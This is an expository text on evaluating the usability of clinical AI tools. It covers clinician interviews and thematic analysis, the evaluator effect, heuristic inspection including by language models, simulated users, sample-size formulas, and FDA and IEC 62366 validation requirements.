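Between February and August 2025, Thai and Lum (2026) remotely interviewed 27 nurses and other clinicians who had used the CARES-ML risk score in their work at Singapore General Hospital's Pre-Admission Center. The score predicts whether a surgical patient will die within 30 days or spend more than 24 hours in intensive care. The hospital's *SGH deploys prediction-based AI tool to better assess patient’s surgery risk* (2023) reported that it was over 90 percent accurate in testing.

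Staff thought the score was promising for ambiguous cases but added little in routine ones. It gave them a general risk without clear instructions on what to do, so using it felt like a procedure rather than part of patient care. They could not see what went into the score and had little evidence that it improved outcomes. They also described a fragmented interface and inconsistent training. Professional hierarchy and unclear roles meant nobody felt fully responsible for the score.

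A live session could have revealed the fragmented interface, but the uncertainty about responsibility would be hard to reproduce with one participant in a quiet room. Interviews cannot show how often staff changed a plan because of the score. To measure that, the hospital would need to compare its logs with the patients' records.

### From transcripts to themes

Thematic analysis is the usual way to find patterns in interviews. It takes five steps:

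1. Transcribe the recordings. The Emory team used automatic transcription and then corrected the text by hand.
2. Code the text by attaching a short label to each relevant passage. A nurse's remark that "the number went up but she looked fine" might get the code "score conflicts with bedside impression".
3. Collect the codes in a codebook and define each one, so that another person can apply it.
4. Check with a second coder. In the Dutch study, two colleagues applied the first researcher's codebook to four of the 16 interviews. The three then discussed disagreements and renamed or merged codes where necessary.
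5. Group related codes into themes and compare each theme with the original passages. The Emory team reduced about 690 coded passages to 36 themes, which they sorted into six clusters.

Codes can come from the transcripts or from an existing theory. Thai and Lum took theirs from the transcripts, then sorted them under an established framework for why health technologies fail to catch on. This allows for unexpected findings and still makes the results comparable with other studies.

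The two Emory coders agreed on more than 85 percent of their early coding before they discussed it. Such percentages can be misleading when a code is rare. Suppose two coders each apply a code to five of 100 passages, with no overlap. Their agreement is 90 percent because neither marked the other 90 passages, but they never agreed on where the code applied.

Agreement between coders doesn't mean that their themes are the only possible ones. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed the 16 Dutch interviews, starting with codes from the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI and then drawing on social studies of science. They found five themes instead of four. The first analysis had concentrated on the information that clinicians need. The second brought out the contrast between clinicians, who wanted to know how to use and act on an output, and AI experts, who stressed technical characteristics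 and performance figures. A usability team should therefore write down its question before it starts coding, because studying which features cause trouble requires different codes from studying why staff resist the tool.

### When to stop interviewing

Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which new interviews produce no new codes. Darla and colleagues judged that they had reached saturation after the tenth of their 11 interviews, which left only one to confirm it. A view held by one clinician in ten has a 31 percent chance of never coming up in 11 interviews (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). The sample included only three physicians, so a concern specific to physicians had even fewer chances to appear. A team that compares novices with experts should therefore judge saturation separately for each group.

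Darla and colleagues also justified their sample size by information power, the principle that researchers need fewer interviews if the question is narrow, the participants have relevant experience, the conversations are rich and an established theory guides the work. These are sensible reasons for a small sample, but readers cannot check them as easily as a count of new codes.

Mingels and colleagues instead set a quota of eight people per group in advance because clinicians had little time. They invited 26 clinicians to recruit eight. A quota makes planning easier but doesn't show how much the team might have missed.

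When researchers add a question to the interview guide partway through a study, they have fewer interviews in which to reach saturation on it. For *Navigating the doctor-patient-AI relationship*, researchers interviewed 15 primary care physicians and added a question about AI's effect on the doctor-patient relationship after the first six interviews, which left only nine to cover it.

### When people cannot say why

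People do not always know why they acted as they did. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) studied 22 endoscopists who judged 96 videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They assessed the videos with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. In 165 of 1,034 decisions (16 percent), the endoscopists gave a wrong diagnosis although the AI was right. They were also wrong without the AI in 154 of these cases, and right without it in the other 11.

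In individual interviews afterwards, the endoscopists often could not say specifically why they had disregarded the AI and said that it "did not feel right". Sometimes they gave a concrete reason, such as a video that showed the lesion at a different magnification from the one they would have used.

Experienced clinicians often recognize a pattern without going through steps they could report. Some of the endoscopists may also have forgotten individual videos after watching so many. If pressed for a reason, they may invent one, as people can when commenting over a recording. Roser and colleagues attribute all 165 cases to "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to trust software, but they inferred this from the results. That label would cover both an endoscopist who ignored the AI's advice and one who considered it carefully and still saw no tumor.

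Other studies have found a gap between what clinicians say about AI and how they use it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that doctors' ratings of how useful the AI's explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found that experts thought AI less helpful or trusted it less than non-experts did in four of five studies. But seven of 11 studies of behavior found no clear link between expertise and how clinicians acted on AI advice. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies differ, but a consultant who expresses distrust in an interview may still follow the tool's advice on the ward.

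### Politeness, rank and the developer

Participants may know their reasons but not give them, because people tend to be polite about a product when they think the interviewer wants praise. *Investigation of opposition to diagnostic or therapeutic procedures in older people*, a plan for interviewing hospital patients, argues that an interviewer who clearly came to listen helps people move away from the answers they think are expected. Asking "What would you change first?" also makes criticism a normal part of the conversation.

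Rank can have a similar effect. A nurse may not want to tell a senior doctor that the doctors ignore the score, and a student may hide confusion from someone who will later grade them. Interviewing participants individually, rather than juniors and seniors together, reduces this risk, as does using an interviewer from outside their chain of command.

Participants find it hardest to criticize a tool in front of the person who made it. *Examining explainable clinical decision support systems with think aloud protocols* excluded one oncologist's data because the oncologist had helped develop the model. But the study recruited its participants through a computer scientist on the project team, who also arranged the sessions. At Emory, several researchers were involved in the trial of the tool they based the alerts on, and they acknowledged that this could make their account of such systems too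 favorable. They asked a colleague not directly involved in the trial to settle coding disagreements, which helps with the analysis but doesn't make participants more willing to criticize the tool.

Developers can still contribute questions beforehand and, if participants agree, watch the recording later. The *COREQ (COnsolidated criteria for REporting Qualitative research) checklist* covers who conducted the interviews, their occupation and whether they already knew the participants. Readers can use these details to judge how free participants were to complain.

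### Checking reasons against behavior

These weaknesses matter less when the interviewer starts from something the participant did. In Roser and colleagues' study, the AI's highlighting sometimes stayed on the screen steadily and sometimes flickered. The highlighting was steady in 82 percent of the changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one, but in only 37.5 percent of the changes from right to wrong. Roser and colleagues do not mention flicker among the reasons they report from the interviews. An interviewer could have replayed a flickering case and asked the endoscopist what they made of the highlighted area.

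Replaying the session lets the team check a user's answer, though it cannot guarantee that the answer is true. If a doctor says, "I looked at the oxygen trend first", the recording will show whether the doctor opened it. The team should keep recorded actions and users' accounts apart, as Sivaraman and colleagues did when they reported how doctors used the AI's information separately from how the doctors thought it influenced them.

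The team can then test the explanation by changing the design. Suppose several nurses say they read "50 percent" as a measure of how ill the patient was at that moment. The developers could relabel the number "chance of needing a breathing tube in the next 48 hours" and run the same cases with new participants. If they read the number correctly, the nurses' explanation was probably right. If they still misread it, the team should go back to the recordings and look for another cause.

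## From recordings to a ranked list of problems

After a round of sessions, a team has hours of video, and the developers need to know what to fix first. Each analyst marks and describes the breakdowns in the recordings and matches those that recur across sessions. The analysts then merge their lists, rate how severe each problem is, name a cause and propose a change. This analysis starts from what users did and uses their words to explain it, whereas thematic analysis of interviews starts from what people said.

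### One flaw in two sessions

Suppose a junior doctor in the first week of an intensive care job and a senior consultant both try the breathing-tube reader for the first time, on the same X-ray. The tube is too deep, and the reader correctly flags it. The screen also shows an unlabeled colored box where the tube's tip should be. The junior doctor mistakes the box for the tip, concludes that the tube is in the right place and dismisses the flag as a false alarm. The consultant finds the tip on the X-ray without using the box and agrees with the flag, but spends 20 seconds wondering what the box is for.

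Analysts can easily spot the consultant's breakdown, because the recording contains a pause and a puzzled remark, but they could easily miss the junior doctor's, because the doctor worked quickly and sounded sure. They therefore have to check every decision against the right answer for the case, as well as looking for pauses, backtracking and requests for help. In the Danish study of nurses using a patient record, Kjeldskov and colleagues wrote a log of two to four pages for each session, giving the exact times of the nurse's actions and noting any help she received.

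A problem description should show a developer what to look at and why it matters. "User took the unlabeled target box for the tip of the tube and dismissed a correct alert" does this by giving the feature, the misunderstanding and the consequence, while "User confused by display" is too vague. The longer description also leaves the choice of remedy open, whereas "box needs a label" prescribes one.

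Matching takes more judgment. One doctor rejected a correct alert and the other lost 20 seconds, so an analyst would list two problems if grouping breakdowns by what happened to the user, but only one if grouping them by the feature at fault. Grouping by feature usually suits a design team better, because one change to the box would help both doctors. The team should choose a grouping rule before it starts, since the rule affects the length of the list and the number of users each problem seems to affect.

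If several analysts take part, each should review the recordings alone before they merge their lists of problems. In Kjeldskov and colleagues' study, the two analysts discussed the problems they had found one at a time until they agreed on each.

### Worst case or average

Analysts often give each problem a single severity rating, but here that would hide the difference between the two doctors. With a separate rating for each user, as in the Danish study, the box is rated 3 (critical) for the junior doctor and 1 (cosmetic) for the consultant.

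The team then has to combine the ratings. Say that two more doctors take part and find the box merely odd, and that the reader logs all four out between patients, which costs time but endangers nobody:

| Problem | Junior doctor A | Junior doctor B | Consultant A | Consultant B | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled box | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Logout between patients | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |

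The logout ranks first by average rating, while the box ranks first by worst rating. For a clinical tool the worst rating is the safer guide, because a misplaced tube that stays in place can harm a patient. But one odd session or one harsh analyst can push a problem to the top, and adding participants can never lower its worst rating. The average depends on who takes part, so with ten consultants and one junior doctor the box would look almost harmless. The average also doesn't show how many people met the problem. A useful list therefore gives the worst rating, the average and the number of people affected, separately for novices and experts.

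Sometimes the choice between worst-case and average ratings makes little difference. For the 43 problems that the Danish nurses met in both rounds, the mean worst-case rating fell from 2.19 to 1.84, almost exactly as much as the average rating did.

### Naming a cause

Who has to act depends on the cause of the problem. A wrong output suggests a problem with the model, while a correct output that the user misreads suggests a problem with the interface. The workflow is at fault if the alert arrives after the doctor has already moved the tube, and the training is at fault if the doctor never learned that the image can be enlarged.

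In the example the flag was right, so retraining the model would not help. The hospital could teach doctors what the box means, but it would have to teach every new doctor. It would be better to write "target" next to the box and give the tip its own marker.

Many breakdowns have more than one cause. When a user follows a wrong output, the model has erred, but the screen may also have hidden the evidence that would have exposed the error. If the team planted the error, it is not a finding, so the analyst should record only how the user dealt with it.

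### Two analysts, two lists

Different analysts extract different problems from the same recordings, which researchers call the evaluator effect. Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998), in *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, had four evaluators separately analyze the same four videotaped sessions. Of the 93 problems they found in total, only 20 percent were found by all four evaluators, and 46 percent were each found by only one.

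Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe problems from the full list of 93. No problem appeared on all four lists. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (1998), a companion paper by the same researchers, reported that severe problems were easier to spot. Of the severe problems, 41 percent were found by all four evaluators and 22 percent by only one.

The usual measure is any-two agreement, the number of problems that two analysts both found divided by the number that at least one of them found. In the Danish study both analysts found 64 problems, one alone found 17 and the other alone found 22:

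64 ÷ (64 + 17 + 22) = 64 ÷ 103 ≈ 62 percent.

The first analyst found 81 problems and the second found 86. The list would have lacked 22 problems if only the first had worked on it, and 17 if only the second had.

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how many problems both analysts missed. The second analyst found 64 of the first one's 81 problems, or 79 percent. If the 86 problems the second analyst found were also 79 percent of all the problems in the recordings, the total is 86 ÷ 0.79, or about 109, and both analysts missed about six. The true number is probably higher, because problems that are hard for one analyst to see tend to be hard for the other.

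Kjeldskov and colleagues regard their agreement as high, and by the standards of the field it is. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collects 33 results with a median agreement of 27 percent, but many of those analysts had used different tasks, users or methods. For analysts who had watched the same participants, Sauro gives a median of 59 percent, although the ten such results listed in the article have a median of about 51 percent. The two Danish analysts probably agreed more because they belonged to the same research team and shared a written definition of a usability problem.

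Experience does not remove the effect. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) asked 19 usability professionals to analyze recorded sessions with five users. Nine of them watched moderated sessions. On average, each of the nine reported 33 percent of the problems they found between them, and 50 percent of those that at least one of them rated critical or serious. These percentages look worse than the Danish ones partly because nine people find more problems between them than two do. More worryingly, of the problems that several of the nine reported, 24 percent were rated critical by one professional and minor by another.

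Some of the disagreement comes from matching, which means deciding which reported problems are the same. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators run usability tests and then match the problems they found, first individually and then in teams. Ten specialists matched the same problems independently. The three sets of matches gave evaluator effects of similar size but differed fundamentally in which problems were counted as the same. Any agreement figure, including the 62 percent above, therefore depends partly on who did the matching.

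*The evaluator effect* (2003), a review of 11 studies, attributes the effect to vague goals, vague procedures and vague criteria for what counts as a problem. Better definitions reduce the effect but cannot eliminate it, so the review's simplest advice is to use more than one evaluator. For a clinical tool, it makes sense for one of them to be a clinician, who can notice a dangerous decision even when the session looks smooth on the recording.

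### Inspection without users

Usability specialists can also look for problems without watching users. In a heuristic evaluation, several specialists separately compare the interface with a list of design principles, or heuristics, and then merge their findings. Most use Jakob Nielsen's ten principles, which include telling users what the system is doing, using words they know and letting them undo mistakes. The specialists usually rate the severity of each problem as 0 (not a problem), 1 (cosmetic), 2 (minor), 3 (major) or 4 (a catastrophe that the developers must fix before release).

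In *Assessing the Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System*, Cho, Keenan and colleagues (2022) used this method on a program that suggests palliative care measures to nurses. Six specialists with doctorates in informatics, four of them from nursing, worked through two patient cases and filled in a checklist. The program scored worst on user control and error prevention, with a mean severity of 2.00 for each. For example, users could not correct certain patient scores after entering them, and one menu had three ways to close it.

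The specialists also noticed that the program's pain scale was reversed, with 1 meaning severe pain, though nurses normally use 1 for mild pain. The nursing specialists repeatedly urged the team to fix the scale, but the principle it violated, a match between the system and the real world, had a mean severity of only 1.00. The scale shows the same weakness of averages as the unlabeled box. It also shows why inspections of clinical software need to include people who know the clinical work.

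### The same tool, inspected and tested

Rizvi, Faisal and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Usability Methods to Evaluate Clinical Decision Support*, used both methods to test one tool for preventing blood clots in patients with a brain injury. These patients are at risk of clots, but drugs that prevent clots can worsen bleeding in the brain. The tool applies a guideline, without machine learning, and issues seven kinds of alert about when to scan the patient again and when to start the drugs.

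Three evaluators inspected the tool, starting from screenshots. Five trauma clinicians then used it in a test version of the hospital's record system, thinking aloud through nine scenarios in video calls of up to 90 minutes. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 66 problems. Seventeen came only from the inspection, 43 only from the sessions and six from both. Eleven of the 43 were side effects of the test system, such as having to refresh the screen by hand to simulate the passage of time. Without those 11, 32 of the remaining 55 problems came only from the sessions.

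| Severity | Found by inspection | Found in user sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | 6 | 6 |
| Minor | 17 | 20 |
| Major | 0 | 10 |
| Catastrophic | 0 | 2 |

Both columns include the six shared problems. All 12 major and catastrophic problems came from the clinicians. The evaluators mostly noticed inconsistent formatting and wording, such as the tool's use of both "snooze" and "lockout time" for the same thing. The clinicians wanted to see the evidence behind the recommendations, disputed some of the thresholds and asked for laboratory results on the same screen. They also encountered an ordering process that looped endlessly, which a screenshot could not have shown.

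The comparison somewhat favors the sessions because one of the three evaluators was an undergraduate and there were more clinicians than evaluators. The team also fixed problems as the inspections found them, so the clinicians may never have encountered some of those problems, which would lower the overlap. Still, a team that had only inspected this tool would have released it with two catastrophic problems. They would not have learned of these from the System Usability Scale questionnaire either, since the clinicians gave the tool a mean score of 77.5, which the researchers interpret as good.

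Inspection needs no users' time, so, like other cheap tests, it should come before the sessions with clinicians.

### Language models as inspectors

Since 2025, several teams have tested whether a language model can do the inspection. In three studies, researchers gave a model screenshots and Nielsen's ten principles and compared its reports with those of human inspectors.

Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?*, tested GPT-4o on a public website about mineral production. Campos, Marques and Nakamura (2025), in *Will AI also replace inspectors?*, tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a prototype that helps pediatric intensive care staff calculate an early-warning score. Zhong, McDonald and Hsieh (2025), in *Synthetic Heuristic Evaluation*, tested GPT-4 on a rental app and a language-learning app. The overlap below for this last study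 is calculated from its published totals.

| Study | Problems people found | Of these, also found by AI | Found only by AI | False reports by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerino and colleagues | 66 | 14 (21%) | 27 | 27 |
| Campos and colleagues | 72 | 33 (46%) | 55 | 31 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 147 | 85 (58%) | 99 | 95 |

In all three studies, the models missed many problems that people found and found others that people missed. Zhong and colleagues' model found 73 percent of the joint list of real problems for one app and 77 percent for the other, while five practitioners together found 57 and 63 percent. The model did worse than the practitioners on problems that involve several screens, such as inconsistent terms, finding six of 13 while they found 11. It found nine of the 14 catastrophic problems, and the practitioners found ten.

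The false reports were typically about missing loading signs or error checks, which a still image cannot show, or about misaligned labels that were actually aligned. Models also reported the same problem more than once, and 43 of GPT-4o's 111 reports on the mineral website were duplicates. *Recommending Usability Improvements with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that merges reports whose wording is similar enough. If the similarity threshold is too low, the tool merges different problems, and if it is too high, duplicates remain.

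The overlap figures depend on how loosely the researchers matched reports. Guerino and colleagues matched GPT-4o's report of "difficulty accessing support or help directly" with a specialist's complaint that nothing explained a percentage. A stricter reader would reject that match, which would lower the 21 percent overlap.

The same model can also give different results from one run to the next. Platt (2025), in *Catching UX Flaws in Code*, had GPT-4o inspect software code repeatedly. The runs agreed on whether a problem existed 84 percent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.50, and the severity ratings varied. Zhong and colleagues got more consistent results from screenshots, with repeated runs over three months recovering about 94 percent of the first run's findings.

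The clinical prototype is the most relevant test here, but all four human inspectors came from computing, so nobody in the comparison was well placed to notice a fault like the reversed pain scale. None of the three studies compared the models' findings with problems seen in live sessions, where the brain-injury study suggests the worst ones appear. *UXBench* (2026) instead proposes testing whether an interface measurably improves when a program acts on the model's report. That would avoid the matching problem, but a better score on a benchmark interface would still not show that a nurse reads an alert correctly.

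For now, a language model can serve as a cheap extra inspector, but a person has to check every problem it reports. Campos and colleagues got their best coverage by combining the human inspectors with Gemini, which together found 84 percent of all known problems.

### Simulated users

Other researchers use language models in place of users. Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, took 12 studies in which 3,431 people had clicked on a screen where they would start a task. They gave GPT-4.1 the same screens and tasks, plus descriptions of the participants. The model's most frequent click matched the participants' in 71 percent of tasks, but the overall pattern of clicks differed significantly in 53 percent.

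People clicked on an average of nine different elements per task, and the simulated users clicked on about five. Some people misunderstood a label and clicked on a similar one with another meaning. The simulation left out these mistakes, which are the important part for usability testing. A simulated doctor of this kind might well read the colored box correctly and never expose the problem. Neither more detailed personas nor the newer GPT-5.2, with or without step-by-step reasoning, made the simulation much more human. The researchers all work for UXtweak, which runs a user-testing platform, so they have an interest in the result. But *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) also found that a language model navigated apps well without reproducing how people behave in them.

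Training on data from real users may narrow the gap. *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (April 2026) describes an attempt to fine-tune agents that operate a program so that their ratings of it and their routes through it are closer to people's. Simulated users already have a more modest use in rehearsing studies. *UXAgent* (2025) lets researchers run a study with them and correct flaws in the procedure before recruiting anyone. A clinical team could find out this way that a task is impossible to finish before a consultant spends an hour on it.

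## How many sessions of each kind, and what regulators and journals ask for

Live sessions take clinicians' time, so a team has to decide how many to run and how to divide them between novices and experts. A short formula gives a first answer. Regulators expect a minimum number of users for finished medical devices, and a reporting guideline covers what researchers should publish about the users in early clinical studies.

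### Where "five users" comes from

The discovery rate, p, is the probability that one session with one user exposes a given usability problem. The session misses the problem with probability 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, two of them both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and n sessions all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one session exposes it is therefore

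1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each session has a 31 percent chance of exposing a problem, the chance of finding it at least once is 52 percent after two sessions, 67 percent after three and 84 percent after five.

In the early 1990s, Jakob Nielsen and Tom Landauer averaged results from many projects and found that a single test user reveals about 31 percent of usability problems. Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, concluded that five users find about 85 percent of the problems and that later users mostly repeat what the team has already seen. He recommended that a team with the budget for 15 users run three rounds of five and improve the design after each. The second round finds most of what the first one missed, leaving about 2 percent of the original problems unfound, and shows whether the fixes worked or caused new problems.

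Researchers still rely on Nielsen and Landauer's figure for the best number of participants in a small project. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice* (2026) cites it for the choice of seven people to test a conversational AI that advises on buying a laptop. The participants rated the advisor highly, but the sessions revealed seven usability problems, the worst of them in how it explained its ranking of the products.

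### Why five is often too few

The 85 percent figure depends on every problem being equally easy to find. If half of a tool's problems have a discovery rate of 0.57 and the other half 0.05, the average is still 0.31. But five users will find 99 percent of the easier half and only 23 percent of the harder half, or 61 percent overall. Fifteen users will find 77 percent, while the formula with the average rate gives more than 99 percent.

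A team also has to estimate p from its own sessions, and the simplest estimate is too high. It divides the average number of problems per user by the number of different problems found across all users. That total leaves out problems nobody has met yet, so with one user the estimate is always 100 percent.

Borsci, Macredie and colleagues (2014), in *How many testers are needed to assure the usability of medical devices*, describe a correction. If n users met N problems, N₁ of which only one user met, and the simple estimate is p₀, the corrected rate is

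½ × [p₀ ÷ (1 + N₁/N) + (p₀ − 1/n) × (1 − 1/n)].

A large N₁ lowers the result, because many problems seen only once suggest that others remain unseen. The 1/n terms lower it further when there are few users.

Suppose five users met 20 different problems, averaging seven each, and ten of those problems were each met by only one user. The simple estimate of the chance that a user meets a given problem is 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35. The corrected estimate is ½ × [0.35 ÷ 1.5 + 0.15 × 0.8], or about 0.18. The simple estimate implies that the five sessions found 88 percent of all the problems and missed about three, while the corrected one implies that they found 62 percent and missed about 12.

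Luck matters as well. Faulkner (2003), in *Beyond the five-user assumption*, tested 60 people and then drew random sets of them to see what a smaller test would have found. The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, which regulates medical devices, reproduces the results for 100 sets of each size:

| Users in the set | Problems found, average set | Problems found, worst set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
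| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

The average set of five did as well as Nielsen predicted, but a real team has only one set and can't tell whether it got a good one. Faulkner's participants varied in their experience with computers and with the program, which may explain part of the spread. The percentages are slightly too high, since they leave out any problem that none of the 60 users met.

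### Dividing the sessions between two groups

Nielsen warned that the formula holds only for users who are alike. If novices and experts meet a problem at different rates, the team can give each group its own p. With a novices and b experts, the probability of finding the problem is

1 − (1 − p_novice)ᵃ × (1 − p_expert)ᵇ.

Take two problems in the breathing-tube reader. Problem A is the unlabeled colored box, which 40 percent of tool novices stumble over but only 5 percent of tool experts. Problem B is the reader's poor handling of two X-rays from the same day, which only 2 percent of novices get far enough to meet, compared with 35 percent of experts. The team has time for six sessions:

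| Who takes part | Finds A | Finds B | Finds both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six novices | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Six experts | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Three of each | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

For example, the mixed group's chance of finding problem A is 1 − 0.60³ × 0.95³ = 1 − 0.216 × 0.857 = 0.81. The last column is the product of the two chances, assuming that meeting one problem doesn't affect the chance of meeting the other.

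The mixed group has by far the best chance of finding both problems, but it is worse than six novices at finding A and worse than six experts at finding B. A team that already suspects the box would do better to invite novices. Mixing suits a team that doesn't know which problems the tool has, though it still leaves a one-in-four chance of missing B. With six novices and six experts, the chances of finding each problem rise to 0.97 for A and 0.93 for B.

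Fixing the number of novices and experts in advance also helps. If the team takes the first six volunteers and each is as likely to be a novice as an expert, the chances fall to 0.78 for A and 0.71 for B, because the six may be nearly all of one kind.

Mixing novices and experts finds no more problems than testing one group when both groups meet the same problems at the same rates. The formula then reduces to the one for a single group, and only the total number of sessions counts. Mixing also helps little when the rates differ slightly. If novices meet one problem at a rate of 0.30 and another at 0.20, and experts the reverse, six novice sessions will find 1.62 of the two problems on average, and three sessions with each group will find 1.65. If one group meets every problem more often than the other, mixing finds fewer problems on average than running all the sessions with that group.

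The number of sessions needed with each kind of user therefore depends on how much the groups differ, and the evidence on that is mixed. Fewer than half of the Danish nurses' problems appeared in both rounds, while the American novice and expert residents shared nearly all of theirs. Outside medicine, *Usability Evaluation for Online Professional Search in the Dutch Archaeology Domain* (2021) reports a test of a search system with ten archaeologists from universities, government and commercial firms. Of the 31 problems, 18 each appeared in only one of these groups. Hardly any new problems appeared after the fifth user, but the ninth, the only commercial excavator, added two. As with the nurses, chance probably explains part of the difference between groups.

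Nielsen recommends testing three or four users from each group when there are two groups, and three from each when there are more. For a clinical AI tool with novice and expert users, three or four of each is a reasonable first round, as long as another round follows.

Planting wrong outputs also raises p. If a language-model assistant gives a misleading reply in one session in five, and half of the users who see it are misled, p is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, and six sessions have a 47 percent chance of exposing the problem. If every user sees a saved copy of the reply, p rises to 0.50 and the chance to 98 percent. Choosing the cases can thus help more than recruiting extra users.

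### Thirty-four users of an infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, and a wrong setting can kill. Martin Schmettow and colleagues tested a prototype with 34 users, a very large sample for a usability test, and found a smaller share of the problems than much of the literature suggested they would (*With how many users should you test a medical infusion pump*, 2013). They recommend larger samples. Their results also varied a lot at small and moderate sample sizes, partly because the users differed so much from one another.

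Vos (2011) appears to describe the same test in *Quantitative and Efficient Usability Testing in High Risk System Development*, a master's thesis at the University of Twente. Vos estimated that the 34 users had met about 80 percent of the pump's problems, less than the 85 percent that Nielsen expected from five users. If all the problems had been equally visible, that result would imply a discovery rate of under 5 percent. The share rose to 90 percent when Vos removed findings that, on reflection, seemed not to be usability problems, so the estimate depends on how strictly the analysts define a problem. The problems differed only slightly between the pump's two user groups.

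Schmettow and colleagues advise teams not to fix the number of users beforehand. In their "late control" strategy, the team sets a target, such as finding 85 percent of the problems, updates its estimate of the percentage found as the sessions proceed, and stops when the estimate reaches the target. The estimate comes from a table with a row for each user and a column for each problem, which *Estimating the number of usability problems affecting medical devices* calls a discovery matrix. A cell contains a 1 if the user met the problem and a 0 if not. Schmettow and colleagues fit a statistical model to the table that accounts for some problems being harder to find than others and for problems that no user has met. The model matched the pump data much better than earlier models did.

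The drawback is that a hospital or manufacturer can't know at the start what the test will cost. A team can limit the uncertainty by agreeing on a maximum number of sessions and, if it reaches that maximum first, reporting the estimated share of problems found.

### Formative and summative testing

The testing described so far is formative, meaning a team looks for problems while it can still change the design. In summative testing, a manufacturer checks whether people can use the finished product safely. FDA calls this human factors validation testing and applies stricter rules to it.

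Participants in a validation test have to represent the intended users and work with the final design in realistic conditions. They perform every critical task, meaning every task in which a mistake could cause serious harm. They don't think aloud, because people don't do so at work, and the moderator doesn't help or interfere. They get the same training as real users, then wait an hour or sometimes days before the test, so that they forget as much as real users would. FDA normally excludes the manufacturer's employees. It also wants participants who live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement differ elsewhere.

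If a participant makes a mistake that could seriously harm a patient, the manufacturer has to find out which part of the design caused it and whether a change would prevent it. In FDA's hypothetical example, three participants start flushing a pump's tubing before disconnecting it from the patient. Interviews show that the on-screen options confused them, as well as two other participants who chose correctly. The manufacturer redesigns the screen and tests it again. FDA accepts better training or a better manual as a remedy only with new test data. If users misread the unlabeled box in the breathing-tube reader, for example, the manufacturer would have to test any explanation it added to the instructions.

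### Fifteen users per group

The FDA asks for at least 15 participants from each distinct user population in a validation test. Populations are distinct if they do different tasks with the device, or if differences in their knowledge, experience or expertise could change how they use it. A breathing-tube reader for both newly qualified doctors and senior consultants might therefore need 30 participants, and 45 if nurses use it too.

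The figure of 15 comes from Faulkner's study of 60 users, in which the worst set of 15 found 90 percent of the problems. FDA acknowledges that the published formulas rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice, such as that every user finds problems at the same fixed rate. It describes 15 as a practical minimum and notes that some types of device need more.

A serious mistake may not appear in fifteen sessions even if some users would make it. A mistake that one user in ten would make has a 21 percent chance of not appearing (0.9¹⁵), and one that one user in 100 would make has an 86 percent chance of not appearing. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the rarer mistake at least once, the manufacturer would need 299 participants. FDA expects the manufacturer to use the test to find and understand faults in the design, not to measure how often mistakes happen, so the interviews matter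 as much as the count of mistakes. Slides from the National Academies make the same point and add that interviewers should ask about difficulties even when the participant completed the task.

IEC 62366, the international standard for usability engineering of medical devices, gives similar numbers. Its first part sets out the process, from identifying hazards to the final test, and its second part offers guidance. According to Outsourced Pharma (2019), the guidance suggests five to eight participants for formative tests and 15 per distinct group for the final test. The figure of 15 again comes from Faulkner's study of 60 people using one piece of software, which is largely why the American and international figures agree.

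Borsci and colleagues reviewed the figure when FDA's guidance was still a draft. They object to any number of users chosen in advance, whether five, 15 or 50, because the manufacturer still wouldn't know what share of the problems the test had found. If 50 users find 20 problems, those may be nearly all of the device's problems or only a small part of them. They also point out that other researchers can't reanalyze Faulkner's results because the original data are not available.

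They propose starting with a modest sample and using the results to decide when to stop. After each user, the manufacturer updates the table of problems, estimates p by several methods, and calculates the share of problems found so far. For a consumer product, 80 percent may be enough, but they suggest 97 percent for a medical device and 100 percent for some safety-critical tasks. The manufacturer also checks how many users met each problem, since many problems met by only a few users suggest that others remain undiscovered.

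They illustrate this with an earlier test in which 12 people used a new blood pressure monitor and ran into 12 problems. The first five users ran into 11 of them, though four of the problems each affected fewer than half of those users. The estimates of p ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, which put the estimated share of problems found at just under 97 percent. The sixth user ran into the twelfth problem, and the estimate rose to almost 99 percent. The manufacturer could have stopped after six users and saved half of its budget.

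The number of users needed can vary greatly between devices. Thirty-four were not enough for the pump, but six were enough for the monitor. The monitor was an easy case, though, because the participants did only three tasks, one of which was switching it off, and all of them had used blood pressure monitors for at least 11 months. The estimate of 99 percent covers only the problems that experienced users would meet in those three tasks, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the procedure with novices before claiming that it had found nearly everything.

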